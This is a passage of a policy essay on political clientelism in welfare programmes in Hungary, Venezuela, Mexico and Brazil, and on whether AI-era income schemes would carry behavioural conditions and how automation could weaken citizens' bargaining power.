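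Fidesz lost the April 2026 election to the Tisza party after 16 years in power, but *The Dependence Paradox* (Messing and Durst, 2026) shows that its vote share was higher in places where more people had little schooling. In one northern village on election day, Messing and Durst saw a local contractor outside the polling station checking a list, probably of voters, and money changing hands at the sports field. Dependence on mayors only partly explains Fidesz's support in such places, because many people there got their news mainly from state television. Based on limited fieldwork, Messing and Durst also report that poor places where Tisza won tended to have either independent activists or local businesspeople who did not rely on the mayor's network.

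### Food boxes and the homeland card

Since 2016 Venezuela's government has sold subsidised boxes of food through local committees. In 2025 about 82% of households received them, according to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA. Officially, every family in a community with a committee can have a box, with no behavioural condition.

However, the committees have close ties to the ruling party. Rodríguez (2024) explains in *How Clientelism Works* that pro-government organisations and the militia appoint five of the nine members. The neighbour who hands out the boxes typically serves no more than 15 families, and the organisers belong to the same groups that bring people to government rallies. They are unlikely to know how a family voted, but they can easily learn whether it went to a rally or met opposition politicians.

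When food is short, the committees have more power because they decide who goes without. One member told the campaign group Transparencia Venezuela that her committee favoured the president's supporters, since the food came from him. The programme's former national coordinator called accusations of political bias "a complete lie". Yet at a campaign rally in 2018, President Nicolás Maduro suggested a prize for people who voted with their benefit card, and told the crowd, "You give, I give." He later backed away from the idea, which would have broken Venezuelan law.

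The benefit card, known as the homeland card, links each holder to a national database called the Patria System. EUAA says people need the card to get the boxes, although Rodríguez says registration is encouraged but not required. Users must keep their details up to date and answer surveys. The database also holds information about bank transactions and people's relations with family, neighbours and friends. Its website is registered to the ruling party.

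Venezuelans had to renew their cards at booths next to polling stations during the 2017 regional elections, according to the Wilson Center's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections*. The Miami Herald reported during the 2018 presidential race that organisers could scan the cards to see who had voted and go after those who had not. The newspaper cited no evidence that the cards were linked to the voting machines, and the government said the aid carried no political obligation. But the head of a Venezuelan election watchdog told the newspaper that people were afraid of losing their food if they did not vote.

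CSIS's *The Maduro Diet* reports that 83% of pro-Maduro voters called the boxes their main source of food, compared with 14% of independents. Rodríguez points out that a gap of this kind, which looks like favouritism, could appear even if the government treated everyone alike. If it offered a box to anyone who promised to vote for it, its supporters would all accept, because they already intended to vote that way, while many opponents would refuse.

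Rodríguez found a better test in an unexpected election. In November 2021 an opposition candidate was ahead in the count for governor of Barinas, the home state of the late president Hugo Chávez. The Supreme Court annulled the election and ordered a new one for January 2022. Rodríguez used a survey of 2,500 heads of household to compare Barinas with the neighbouring state of Apure, which had no second election. He estimates that the repeat election made the odds of receiving at least one box 3.9 times higher in Barinas than in Apure. People who had voted for a third party gained most, and received about 26% more boxes than people who had voted for the government. The estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, since the raw share of families receiving boxes rose less in Barinas than in Apure.

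The Barinas results suggest that the government was trying to attract undecided voters more than to punish opponents. People in Barinas were no more likely than people in Apure to say that getting a food box depended on their politics. The opposition still won the repeat election by 14 points, so control over people's food does not guarantee their votes when the ballot is secret and the count is reasonably honest.

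### Taking local officials out of the decision

Mexico's Progresa had stricter formal conditions than Venezuela's food boxes but gave local officials much less power. It paid poor mothers if their children went to school and the family attended health checks and talks. The government launched it in 1997, when the main anti-poverty fund had a reputation for helping the ruling party, the PRI, more than the poor.

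De La O's *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* describes how Progresa selected families by fixed poverty criteria and allocated money by a formula set out in the federal budget. A new agency ran the programme without going through governors or mayors. Budget rules stopped the programme from expanding in the six months before an election. From 1998, all printed material for recipients stated that the money did not depend on their vote and that no candidate could grant or withhold it.

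Progresa might still have won votes through gratitude. The government had randomly chosen 320 villages to join in 1998 and made another 186 wait, so by the July 2000 presidential election the first group had been in the programme for 21 months and the second for six. De La O found that early enrolment raised turnout by 5 percentage points and the PRI's share of the voting-age population by 3.7 points, with no effect on the opposition parties' share. De La O thought it unlikely that the PRI had gained these votes by threatening to end the programme, as some political scientists suspected, because both groups were receiving money by then and a party that used threats would have had little reason to spare the villages that joined late.

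In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (2020), Imai, King and Velasco Rivera dispute that Progresa won any votes. De La O had matched villages to voting precincts by name, but the census and electoral offices often used different names for the same village, or the same name for different villages. In one case, the matching assigned a town of over 100,000 people to a precinct whose villages had fewer than 100 inhabitants in total. In a 2018 appendix, Imai and colleagues calculate that the population was wrong in 71% of the precincts. When they located the villages by map coordinates, they found no significant effect on turnout or on the PRI's vote. They also found no benefit to the governing party in their own experiment with a Mexican health insurance programme.

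The corrected data deserve more weight. But every village in the Progresa experiment was in the programme by election day, so the comparison can only show whether 21 months of payments won more votes than six months. Elsewhere, conditional transfers have generally helped governing parties, according to a 2021 review by Araújo cited in *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*. Whether rule-based benefits earn gratitude is therefore unsettled, but neither side in the Mexican dispute found signs that officials had used Progresa to threaten people.

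Benefits with fixed rules may even protect recipients from local politicians. De La O argues that Progresa made it harder for party organisers to punish people for voting against the party, because the organisers no longer controlled the money. In a 2019 study of Brazil, Anderson Frey found that Bolsa Família made local elections more competitive and reduced the advantage of sitting mayors. Although some mayors were tempted to tamper with attendance records, the programme seems to have weakened mayors overall.

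Greater security can make people less dependent on politicians, even when it doesn't come as cash. In a randomised trial in Brazil's dry north-east, Gustavo Bobonis, Paul Gertler and colleagues found that families who got a water cistern asked politicians for fewer private favours and gave fewer votes to sitting mayors. In Mexico, a programme that gave farmers certified rights to their land reduced the PRI's chance of winning local elections by up to an estimated 15%, mainly because more opposition voters turned out. Farmers with a certificate had less reason to fear that an official would take their plot.

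### Discretion, monitoring and formal conditions

Political pressure in these programmes does not correspond to their formal conditions. Mexico and Brazil required school attendance, while Venezuela's food boxes had no formal conditions.

| Programme | Formal behavioural condition | Who could decide individual cases | What they could see | Political use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progresa (Mexico) | School attendance, health checks and talks | Local politicians had little say | Mainly attendance | Little sign of threats |
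| Bolsa Família (Brazil) | School attendance, health checks | School principals, within limits | School attendance | Leniency before elections |
| Public works (Hungary) | Taking part in the work | Mayors | Turnout, known party loyalties | Pressure on some recipients |
| Food boxes (Venezuela) | None | Committees tied to the ruling party | Turnout, rallies, social contacts | Reports of favouritism, public hints at a trade |

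Discretion and monitoring explain the differences better. Where an official could choose who got the benefit and watch what people did in public, there is evidence of pressure. Someone still has to judge whether a formal condition has been met, but that judgement is less dangerous if it concerns only a school register than if it concerns Marta's whole week. Even an unconditional payment would not protect her if the ministry could quietly take her off the list.

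Four countries are too few to prove this, and they differ in other ways, including how free their courts and newspapers are. Governments also choose how much discretion to allow. Mexico's president gave up control over anti-poverty money just as the PRI was losing its majority in the lower house, whereas Fidesz had a two-thirds majority when it gave Hungarian mayors more power over benefits. Fixed rules may therefore be partly a sign that a government is already under some restraint.

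Mexico's design also protected recipients from mayors and governors by moving decisions to a national agency. This works as long as the national government does not make threats itself. A Hungarian mayor needed local knowledge and helpers to pressure a few hundred people. A national payment system that also recorded people's contacts and movements, as Venezuela's partly does, could let a central government pressure millions without local help.

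## Would income schemes for an automated economy carry conditions?

The politicians and AI executives who proposed income schemes in 2026 mostly said who would get the money and where it would come from. Few said whether recipients would have to do anything for it.

### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. The options he names in *Policy on the AI Exponential* include a UBI, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and universal capital accounts. He does not discuss conditions. He ranks meaning and purpose above income, but believes society must work them out for itself because policy cannot directly supply them. On that view, a government would have little reason to send a recipient on a course to give them a sense of purpose.

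His company, Anthropic, has been more specific about conditions. Its Economic Policy Framework (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 10%, Anthropic favours monthly payments to displaced workers whose unemployment insurance has run out, and to new entrants to the labour market who can't find a job "after some period of documented search". Anyone who chose to work in a shortage field, such as elder care, would get more. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, Anthropic would widen eligibility and move benefits towards a common floor. A UBI appears only at that stage, as one of several candidates for further research. The capital accounts would come much earlier. Anthropic suggests letting people draw on them for retraining, relocation and similar costs, which would be a mild restriction on spending.

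Under this plan, a job-search condition would come first and an unconditional income might follow. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could entrench a link between income and employment that society may later need to loosen. Requiring documented job searches looks like one such measure, since by then a government would have staff, contractors and software to check them. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), the company's $200 million research fund could pay for both long trials of unconditional income at a livable level and trials that offer guaranteed jobs to displaced workers.

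Sam Altman of OpenAI used to favour fixed payments, but he told *The Atlantic* in May 2026 that a fixed UBI would not be enough on its own (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He now wants collective ownership that "could be in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted in nicolleweeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*). Compute means processing time on the computers that run AI. If Marta received her share as compute and could not sell it, she could use that income only to run AI.

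OpenAI's policy paper proposes a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a stake. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes its suggestion that the returns could go directly to citizens, and the quoted suggestion mentions no conditions. The omission may not mean much, because OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

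In April 2026 Elon Musk wrote that a "universal high income", paid by federal cheque, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Fortune (2026) describes this income as unconditional but notes that Musk has said little else about it.

Some American politicians have proposed dividends. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas in November 2026 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*), wants to give every US citizen a stake in American AI companies. KSAT's *James Talarico rolls out economic agenda* (2026) mentions the citizenship requirement but no behavioural condition. In the speech presenting the plan, he described his wider programme as being for people "working hard and playing by the rules". That is ordinary campaign language, but it shows that a politician can easily promise everyone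 a share while still praising people who earn theirs.

Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would put half the shares of large AI companies into a public fund. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the fund would pay a 5% annual dividend directly to Americans, but Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) refers to dividends for taxpayers. If "taxpayers" meant people who owe income tax, the dividend would miss most people without wages. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign statement with more than 1,000 signatories, is clearer than any of these plans, calling for a "permanent, unconditional income floor".

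Other proposals would keep obligations. In Britain, Alan Milburn's review of young people outside work and education has taken up the idea of a youth allowance with obligations. Like Anthropic's job-search condition for new entrants, it would apply to people who have not yet had a chance to build savings or a work record. Scholars at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, have generally argued that a UBI would cost too much and discourage work, and that public help should lead people into jobs. But Charles Murray, a long-standing AEI scholar, proposed an unconditional grant in 2006 to replace existing welfare programmes. Murray thought the state could drop its conditions because he expected families and neighbours, knowing that recipients had money coming in, to press them to behave responsibly.

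Leading members of Germany's government have shown some interest in a basic income as a response to AI, while their coalition has moved to tighten the rules for today's unemployed. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz hinted at sympathy for a basic income at a government summit on digital policy. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested that an unconditional one could cushion the disruption from AI, according to Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work* (2026). Yet in October 2025 Merz's coalition agreed to toughen sanctions on people who already claim benefits.

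### The argument from reciprocity

The main moral argument for conditions is that people should give something back. Lawrence Mead argued in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) that citizens have obligations, including work, as well as rights. The British political theorist Stuart White developed a more exact version in *The Civic Minimum* (2003). In simplified form, the argument has four steps:

1. People who willingly share in what others produce should contribute in return, if they can.
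2. Income support is a share of what others produce.
3. Most working-age recipients could make a useful contribution.
4. The state may therefore withhold the payment from people who could contribute but refuse.

The argument is strong in an economy that runs on labour. Suppose ten workers who earn $25 an hour each pay $150 a month in tax towards Marta's $1,500. Each works six hours a month to support her. If she could work and prefers not to, they can reasonably ask why they should work those hours so that she doesn't have to.

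White adds limits that many governments ignore. He thinks the state can fairly enforce the duty only if it gives people decent opportunities and a fair share of what the economy produces. He counts unpaid care as a contribution. He also objects to people who live off an inheritance and do nothing in return, so a fair rule would have to apply to them too.

John Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public funds. The best-known reply is "Why Surfers Should Be Fed", a 1991 article by the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. He argued that nobody alive today made much of what a rich society has, because people inherit land, capital and technology. He saw good jobs as a similar asset, because they are scarce and people get them partly by luck. If everyone has an equal claim to the value of these assets, a surfer who lives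 on her share takes nothing that belongs to the workers.

Critics object that inherited assets are worth little until somebody works with them. The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar made a similar point about land. Suppose Marta owns a field she doesn't want to farm, and a neighbour pays her $500 a month to use it. She gets the $500 only because the neighbour is willing to work, and without him she would have little use for the field. The dispute between Van Parijs and his critics depends largely on how much of the field's value comes from nature and how much from the neighbour's work, which is hard to determine.

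### Participation income

In 1996 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise called a participation income. Everyone who took part in society in some approved way would get the same payment, without a means test. Paid work, looking for work, studying, training, caring for a child or a disabled relative, and approved volunteering would all count. People who were too ill or too old to work would also qualify. In his 2015 book *Inequality*, Atkinson suggested about 35 hours a week as a rough standard. He included the condition largely because he thought voters would never accept a payment to people who chose to do nothing.

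A generous list of qualifying activities excludes hardly anyone, but everyone still has to prove that they qualify. Suppose 3% of a country's 10 million adults do nothing on the list. Refusing them $1,500 each would save $450 million a month, or $45 for every adult in the country. If proving participation takes each adult two hours a month, that adds up to 20 million hours a month. Officials would also have to decide whether an afternoon with one's grandmother counts as care or just a visit. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argued in 2007 that these administrative problems were serious enough to undermine the case for a participation income. An honour system would avoid most of this work, but the condition would then be little more than a statement of what society hopes people will do.

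A participation income might suit a long transition better than a fully automated economy. During the transition, people with jobs and people who have lost theirs for good can qualify under the same rule, and no one has to pretend to look for work. Once hardly anyone has a job, nearly everyone would have to qualify through unpaid activity, which officials find hardest to check.

### When nobody needs the contribution

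In a post-labour economy, income support would be hard to describe as a share of what others produce. Marta's $1,500 would come from the returns on machines, so nobody would work six hours a month to support her. The machines' owners would lose money but no time. Some of them may have designed the machines or risked their savings on them, which is a reason to limit how heavily the state taxes them, but it doesn't explain why Marta should have to spend her afternoons in a particular way.

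Van Parijs's position would become stronger for the same reason. His claim about scarce jobs would no longer apply, but he would hardly need it, because almost all income would come from capital, land and technology. The objection about the field would also be much weaker if a robot did the farming. The neighbour who bought the robot would still deserve something for it, but probably not the whole harvest for ever.

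Politicians who propose AI dividends often make a different argument, that the public has already contributed. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a plan by Bores, a Democratic House candidate in New York, to respond to large-scale job losses. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores justifies the plan by saying that AI companies have built their wealth on "our data, our ideas, our work". Knight's *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (2026) quotes Talarico as saying that people want their "royalty checks". A royalty pays for something the recipient has already done, whatever they do afterwards, so on this argument recipients have already met the demand for reciprocity and there is no room for further conditions.

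Taken literally, though, a royalty would be neither equal nor national. A prolific author supplied more training data than someone who rarely goes online, and a child born next year has supplied none. People in other countries wrote much of the text that AI companies used, but a dividend for US citizens would give them nothing. An equal claim to inherited technology doesn't depend on what each person contributed, so it would support equal payments, but there is no obvious reason to limit it to one country's citizens either.

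People may still have something useful to offer. Some might prefer a human nurse, teacher or football coach even if a machine were more skilled. Anthropic proposes more public spending on such work if unemployment passes its historical peaks, partly because shortages already exist. But if human help remains valuable, a payer can hire people to provide it. A compulsory duty would be necessary only if too few people accepted the work at a decent wage, and a lonely pensioner may not want a carer who comes to protect her own income. Some duties, such as jury service, would remain, but they apply to everyone, and states already enforce them with fines.

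A person can believe that people should contribute if they can and still reject conditions on income support when the economy does not need their work. A dinner guest who offers to wash up has done her part, even if the host has a dishwasher. The duty to contribute is a duty to share work that others would otherwise have to do alone, so it does not require creating unnecessary work.

Enforcement would also conflict with White's own standard of fairness. An heir with $5 million in AI shares could surf all year without reporting to anyone, while Marta would have to account for 20 hours a week. A government that believed in reciprocity would have to test both or neither. It could tax the heir more heavily instead, but Marta would still be the only one required to contribute time.

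### Idleness and purpose

Mead thinks obligations help the people who have to meet them as well as society, so worry about idleness seems likely to outlast the need for labour. Some evidence supports that worry. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that villagers did less with their free time even though they had more of it, and borrowed about half as many library books as before. But the villagers had also become very poor, and they lived among people who thought a grown man should have a job.

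Expectations seem to account for part of the harm of unemployment. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, even though their daily lives hardly changed, as they had no job before or after. The researchers attribute this to the fact that nobody expects a pensioner to work. If the same is true of a whole society without jobs, some of the misery of unemployment would fade as people stopped regarding it as a failure.

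Other research suggests that activity has value that money and changed expectations don't replace. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, giving some paid work, some the same amount of money without work, and some neither. The work improved psychological well-being much more than the cash did. Afterwards, 66% of those who had worked were willing to keep working for a while without pay. People in a refugee camp have unusually few ways to fill a day, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

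The Bangladesh result supports offering people something to do, but most of the refugees who had tried the work wanted it without any threat. A government could likewise fund choirs, workshops and care schemes and let Marta choose. People who would never come forward are a harder problem. Mead would say they most need pressure, but Virginia's food-stamp rule removed homeless people at a higher rate than others, which suggests that a condition often fails with the people who find it hardest to organise their lives.

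### What voters think

Public opinion could keep conditions in place after they stop serving an economic purpose. In an experiment published in 2014, Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen asked about 1,000 Danes and 1,000 Americans about welfare for a fictional man. Some read that he was healthy but had never had a regular job and did not want one. Others read that he had always worked until he was injured and was keen to return. Without these details, Danes were much more generous than Americans. With them, Danes and Americans gave nearly the same answers, and both were far more willing to help the injured man.

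Someone who has lost a job to AI has had bad luck, like the injured man. But the injured man was also keen to work, and the experiment does not separate the effect of his luck from that of his attitude. In a post-labour economy, Marta could be just as unlucky but have no job to be keen on. Voters might then want some other sign of good faith, such as volunteering or taking a course, even if nobody needed the result.

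People also do not always want to compensate someone who loses out through no fault of their own. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik asked Americans how the government should respond to layoffs at a plant, varying the stated cause. People became more willing to give the workers money only when bad management was to blame. When the cause was new technology, support rose for restricting imports but not for financial help. Perhaps people look for a culprit before they decide that somebody is owed something. If so, campaigns that blame AI companies may win more support for payments than campaigns that present automation as nobody's fault.

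Polls on basic income and automation show a divided public. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults to imagine that machines could do most human jobs. If that happened, 60% would favour a guaranteed income for everyone, and 58% would favour a national service programme that paid people to do tasks a machine could do faster or more cheaply. Many respondents must therefore have favoured both. The same year, Gallup asked 3,297 Americans about a basic income for workers who lost their jobs because of AI, and 48% were in favour. Support may have been higher in Pew's poll because people accept unconditional payments more readily when most jobs are gone than when only some are, or because the questions were worded differently.

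Opinions about work conditions also shift with the argument people have just heard. In June 2025 the health research group KFF found that about two-thirds of Americans supported a work requirement for Medicaid. Support fell to about a third after people heard that most recipients already worked and could lose cover because of paperwork. It rose instead to nearly four-fifths after they heard that the rule could reserve Medicaid for groups such as elderly and disabled people. Politicians who want to impose or abolish conditions could therefore change many people's minds.

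None of these researchers asked people to choose the conditions for a basic income in an economy where most jobs had gone. Any answers would have come from people who still have jobs or expect to get one. Someone who has lived on a payment for ten years may see its rules differently from someone who has only paid taxes towards it.

### When most voters are recipients

If most adults lived on the payment, a party that proposed harsh conditions would be threatening its own voters. This is probably the strongest political force against conditions. At present, people on benefits are a minority in most rich countries, many of them don't vote, and the majority can impose rules that it never expects to face. Pensioners are an exception. They are numerous and vote in large numbers, and governments rarely make their pensions depend on how they spend their time.

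However, most recipients would object only to conditions they expected to find difficult. If 95 people in 100 already meet a requirement, most of them will see little danger in it, and they might even gain from it. Suppose a public wealth fund divides $150,000 a month equally among 100 people, so that each gets $1,500. If the fund excludes five of them, the other 95 get $1,579 each. A fixed pot therefore gives the majority a reason to exclude an unpopular few, such as criminals, recent immigrants or people who refuse to send their children to school.

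In Alaska, which has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982, universality has protected ordinary residents from conditions, but not people convicted of serious crimes. The dividend is close to universal, very popular and has no work test. However, residents lose a year's dividend if they were sentenced or imprisoned for a felony during the qualifying year.

Payers have their own reasons to want conditions. A finance ministry saves money each time a recipient fails a condition, and so do the companies and shareholders whose taxes fund the scheme. A governing party may want a quiet population or loyal voters. None of these motives depends on needing people's labour, and cheap automated checks make them all easier to act on. Savings of $1,500 at a time might matter less in a rich automated economy, but owners have usually objected to taxes even when they could afford them.

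### Money that came without conditions

Governments have made large payments without behavioural conditions when an emergency seemed to be nobody's fault. Between March 2020 and March 2021, the US Congress approved three rounds of pandemic payments, of $1,200, $600 and $1,400 per adult. The payments had an income limit but no work test, and people could spend the money as they liked. The tax service in effect added a condition when it told prisoners that they could not have the $1,200. Removing it took a lawsuit, in which a federal court ruled in autumn 2020 that Congress had made no such rule.

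Governments also suspended existing conditions. Many American states stopped requiring people on unemployment insurance to look for work, and Britain paused its job-search rules for three months from March 2020. Both restored the rules as businesses reopened. This is some evidence that governments drop a work test when there is obviously no work, and equally good evidence that they regard the test as normal and will restore it when they can. AI is likely to remove jobs unevenly and over years, so there may never be a point when there is obviously no work.

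The monthly payments to American families with children in 2021 also had no work condition. They ended after six months because Congress didn't renew them. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote the party needed, had wanted a work requirement. Families went back to the earlier tax credit of up to $2,000 a year per child, which in effect had a work condition because it paid little or nothing to parents with very low earnings.

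Taiwan moved from restricted vouchers to cash. In 2020 the government sold each resident NT$3,000 of shopping vouchers for NT$1,000, which expired at the end of the year. In 2021 it issued NT$5,000 of free vouchers. In 2023, after tax revenue exceeded forecasts, it gave everyone NT$6,000 (about US$200) in cash, and in 2025 it approved another NT$10,000. The change seems to reflect the purpose of the money. Vouchers with an expiry date suit a government that wants people to spend quickly in local shops, while a government returning a surplus has less reason to care what people buy.

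In 2025, South Korea's government gave nearly everyone at least 150,000 won (about US$110), and poorer people more, but required them to spend it by the end of November, mostly at small businesses. A universal payment can therefore restrict how people spend it even if it sets no conditions on their behaviour. Voters seem to accept such limits fairly easily when the payment supplements their income, but they might object more to an expiry date on their whole income.

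All these payments were small or temporary, and most recipients had other money. They show that governments can pay almost everyone without checking how people spend their time. They are weaker evidence about a permanent income large enough to live on, which would cost much more and raise much greater worry about idleness.

### Which conditions look likely

The forecast depends on whether the payment begins before or after most jobs have disappeared. The table gives rough judgements for a democracy with working courts.

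| Condition | While many people can still find work | When most people cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Job search or paid work | Very likely | Unlikely to last, but slow to go |
| Approved activity, such as volunteering | Likely for the long-term unemployed | About an even chance |
| Education or training | Likely for young adults | Likely for the young, unlikely for older adults |
| Exclusion of prisoners and some offenders | Very likely | Very likely |
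| Broad scoring of everyday conduct | Unlikely | Unlikely, but less so |
| Limits on spending | Likely on some payments | Likely on extras, less likely on the main income |

The first payments to people displaced by AI will most likely require recipients to look for work. Existing systems and Anthropic's proposal both include this condition, and the United States extended its work requirements in 2025. This forecast could be wrong if a recession is sudden and deep enough to resemble the pandemic.

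Rules against offenders are nearly as likely, because they already exist in schemes that are otherwise generous. American Social Security stops paying pensions to people who spend more than 30 days in prison after a conviction, although they paid into the system while they worked. It is uncertain how far such rules would spread beyond prisoners to people who are fined, join protests or have unpaid debts. Each extension would affect only a few people, so a majority might not resist until there were many such rules.

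Education could plausibly replace job search as a condition for income support. It sounds useful and respectable, colleges would welcome the students, and Milburn's youth allowance and Anthropic's retraining accounts both suggest a shift toward it. A government could require 19-year-olds to study without much opposition from 50-year-olds, but requiring 50-year-olds to return to school every year would be harder because they would be a large share of the electorate.

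The survival of a general activity requirement is the hardest to predict. It has the weakest justification if nobody needs the work, but it would satisfy people who want to see some effort in return, and 58% of Pew's respondents liked something close to it. Much would depend on what the money is called and where it comes from. Government payments called "support" invite questions about who deserves them, whereas shareholders expect to receive dividends without doing anything in return. An activity requirement seems less likely if the AI dividend becomes the usual form of payment than if governments keep extending unemployment benefits year after year.

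The judgements in the table deserve less confidence the further into the future they apply. The next few years will probably resemble the present, with its work tests, exemptions and arguments about fairness. A fully automated economy has no precedent, and the only evidence comes from small dividends, emergency payments and polls of people who still work. The judgements also assume that recipients could vote out a government whose conditions they disliked. If they could not, the payer's own interests would matter much more than public opinion or the moral argument.

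## What happens to citizens' bargaining power when their work is not needed?

People who dislike a condition on their income can turn down the money, or they can join a large group in withholding something the payer needs, such as work, taxes or obedience. Without wages, few people could afford to turn down the money, and a group could put pressure on the payer only if the payer still needed something from it.

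### What one person would accept

A family offered a conditional cash transfer complies when the payment, *T*, is greater than *c*, the cost of complying as the family sees it. Someone who could take a job instead of the payment also has to count that fallback income, *F*. She does better by complying as long as *c* is less than *T* − *F*.

Suppose a citizen is offered a payment of $1,000 with a condition attached. If she could earn $800 in a job instead, she would accept a condition that cost her up to $200. If she could earn nothing, she would accept one that cost her up to $1,000. But if the law guaranteed her $700 of the payment whatever she did, her limit would drop to $300. A guarantee can therefore replace most of the protection that a job used to give her.

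The formula shows how much a payer could demand, though a kind payer might demand nothing. It treats every dollar as equally valuable, so it understates the pressure on people who would go hungry without the payment. Savings would ease that pressure while they lasted.

Wages come with conditions too. When Marta was a bookkeeper, she worked 40 hours a week and followed her employer's instructions, which is more than most benefit offices require. But she could look for another employer if the job became unbearable, and she would have no such alternative if a single national scheme paid everybody.

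### A bargain between citizens and the payer

One person who refuses a payment saves the payer money, but a population that stopped cooperating could seriously harm the payer. The mathematician John Nash published a standard model of this kind of bargain in 1950. Two sides divide 100 units of output, and if they can't agree, each gets only its fallback. In Nash's solution, each side receives its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted. If the citizens' fallback is *a* and the payer's is *b*, citizens get *a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) / 2.

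In an economy that runs on labour, citizens might produce 20 units by working for themselves, while the payer might produce 10 using machines without workers. An agreement between them adds 70 units, and if they split that gain equally, citizens end up with 55. If the machines need no workers, the payer can produce 95 units alone, while citizens, who have no land or machines of their own, get nothing without an agreement. An agreement then adds only 5 units, perhaps by avoiding riots, and an equal split gives citizens 2.5.

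Now suppose that citizens are entitled to 30 units, which the payer must hand over even during a dispute. Their fallback rises to 30, the payer's falls to 65, and citizens get 32.5.

| Situation | Citizens' fallback | Payer's fallback | Added by agreement | Citizens get | Payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer needs workers | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Payer needs no workers | 0 | 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 97.5 |
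| Payer needs no workers, but citizens have an irrevocable entitlement | 30 | 65 | 5 | 32.5 | 67.5 |

With or without the entitlement, bargaining itself brings citizens only 2.5 units once the payer can do without them.

The model assumes that each side acts as one and knows the other's fallback, and that both are equally patient. Real citizens disagree with each other, and a payer could buy off some of them, so even 2.5 may be too high. Above all, the last row assumes that the entitlement holds. If both sides think there is a 50% chance that anyone would enforce it in a dispute, the fallbacks become 15 and 80, and citizens get 17.5. If the payer can cancel it, citizens get 2.5 again.

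A small share of a much larger economy could still be a lot of money. If output grew 22-fold, 2.5% of it would equal the 55 units citizens started with. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes forecasts that advanced AI will raise growth to 20–30% a year. At those rates, output would grow 22-fold in 12 to 17 years. Citizens could then be as rich as before but have far less influence over what happened to the other 97.5%.

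### Why rulers shared power in the past

Several theories hold that ordinary people won their rights because rulers needed them or feared them. The best-known model is by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, summarise it as a problem of trust. When revolution threatens, the rich would rather share their wealth than lose it. But the poor expect them to take it back once the danger has passed, so promising to redistribute isn't enough to prevent a revolt. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because a vote is much harder to take back than a benefit.

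Some evidence from Britain supports this. In 1830 and 1831, English farm labourers rioted and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. The labourers gained little, since most of the new voters were middle-class men.

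Other theories trace citizens' bargaining power to military service, taxes and strikes. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed men and money for war had to bargain with the people who supplied them. Britain gave nearly all men over 21 the vote in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. Power resources theory, which the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi helped to develop, attributes generous welfare states to the strength of unions and left-wing parties. A union can win a pension for its members because a strike would cost their employer more than the pension.

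But rulers also had other reasons to expand voting and schooling. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many British politicians widened the vote because they wanted governments to spend money on sanitation and other public works instead of patronage. Agustina Paglayan found that states in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars, apparently to teach obedience. A government could pursue either aim even if it did not need its citizens' labour.

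These theories are also better at explaining how people won rights than whether they can keep them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat that produced it. If that is correct, citizens who already have the vote would keep their power after their work lost its value, unless someone found a way to ignore or abolish their votes.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

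Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI would erode citizens' power. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten these institutions' power. If AI does the work, educating a child or treating a patient no longer brings in any money. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of incentives to invest in people the intelligence curse. They also expect competition to discourage generosity, because a country that taxed AI companies to pay for a UBI might fall behind one that didn't.

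Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine would take similar dependence on AI companies as a sign that the curse had arrived. Governments are still some way from that. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment provided just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK.

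Another essay in *The Intelligence Curse* argues that although culture and institutions can resist incentives, incentives tend to win in the long run. One of its examples is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have the best weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was cheap enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power became less concentrated.

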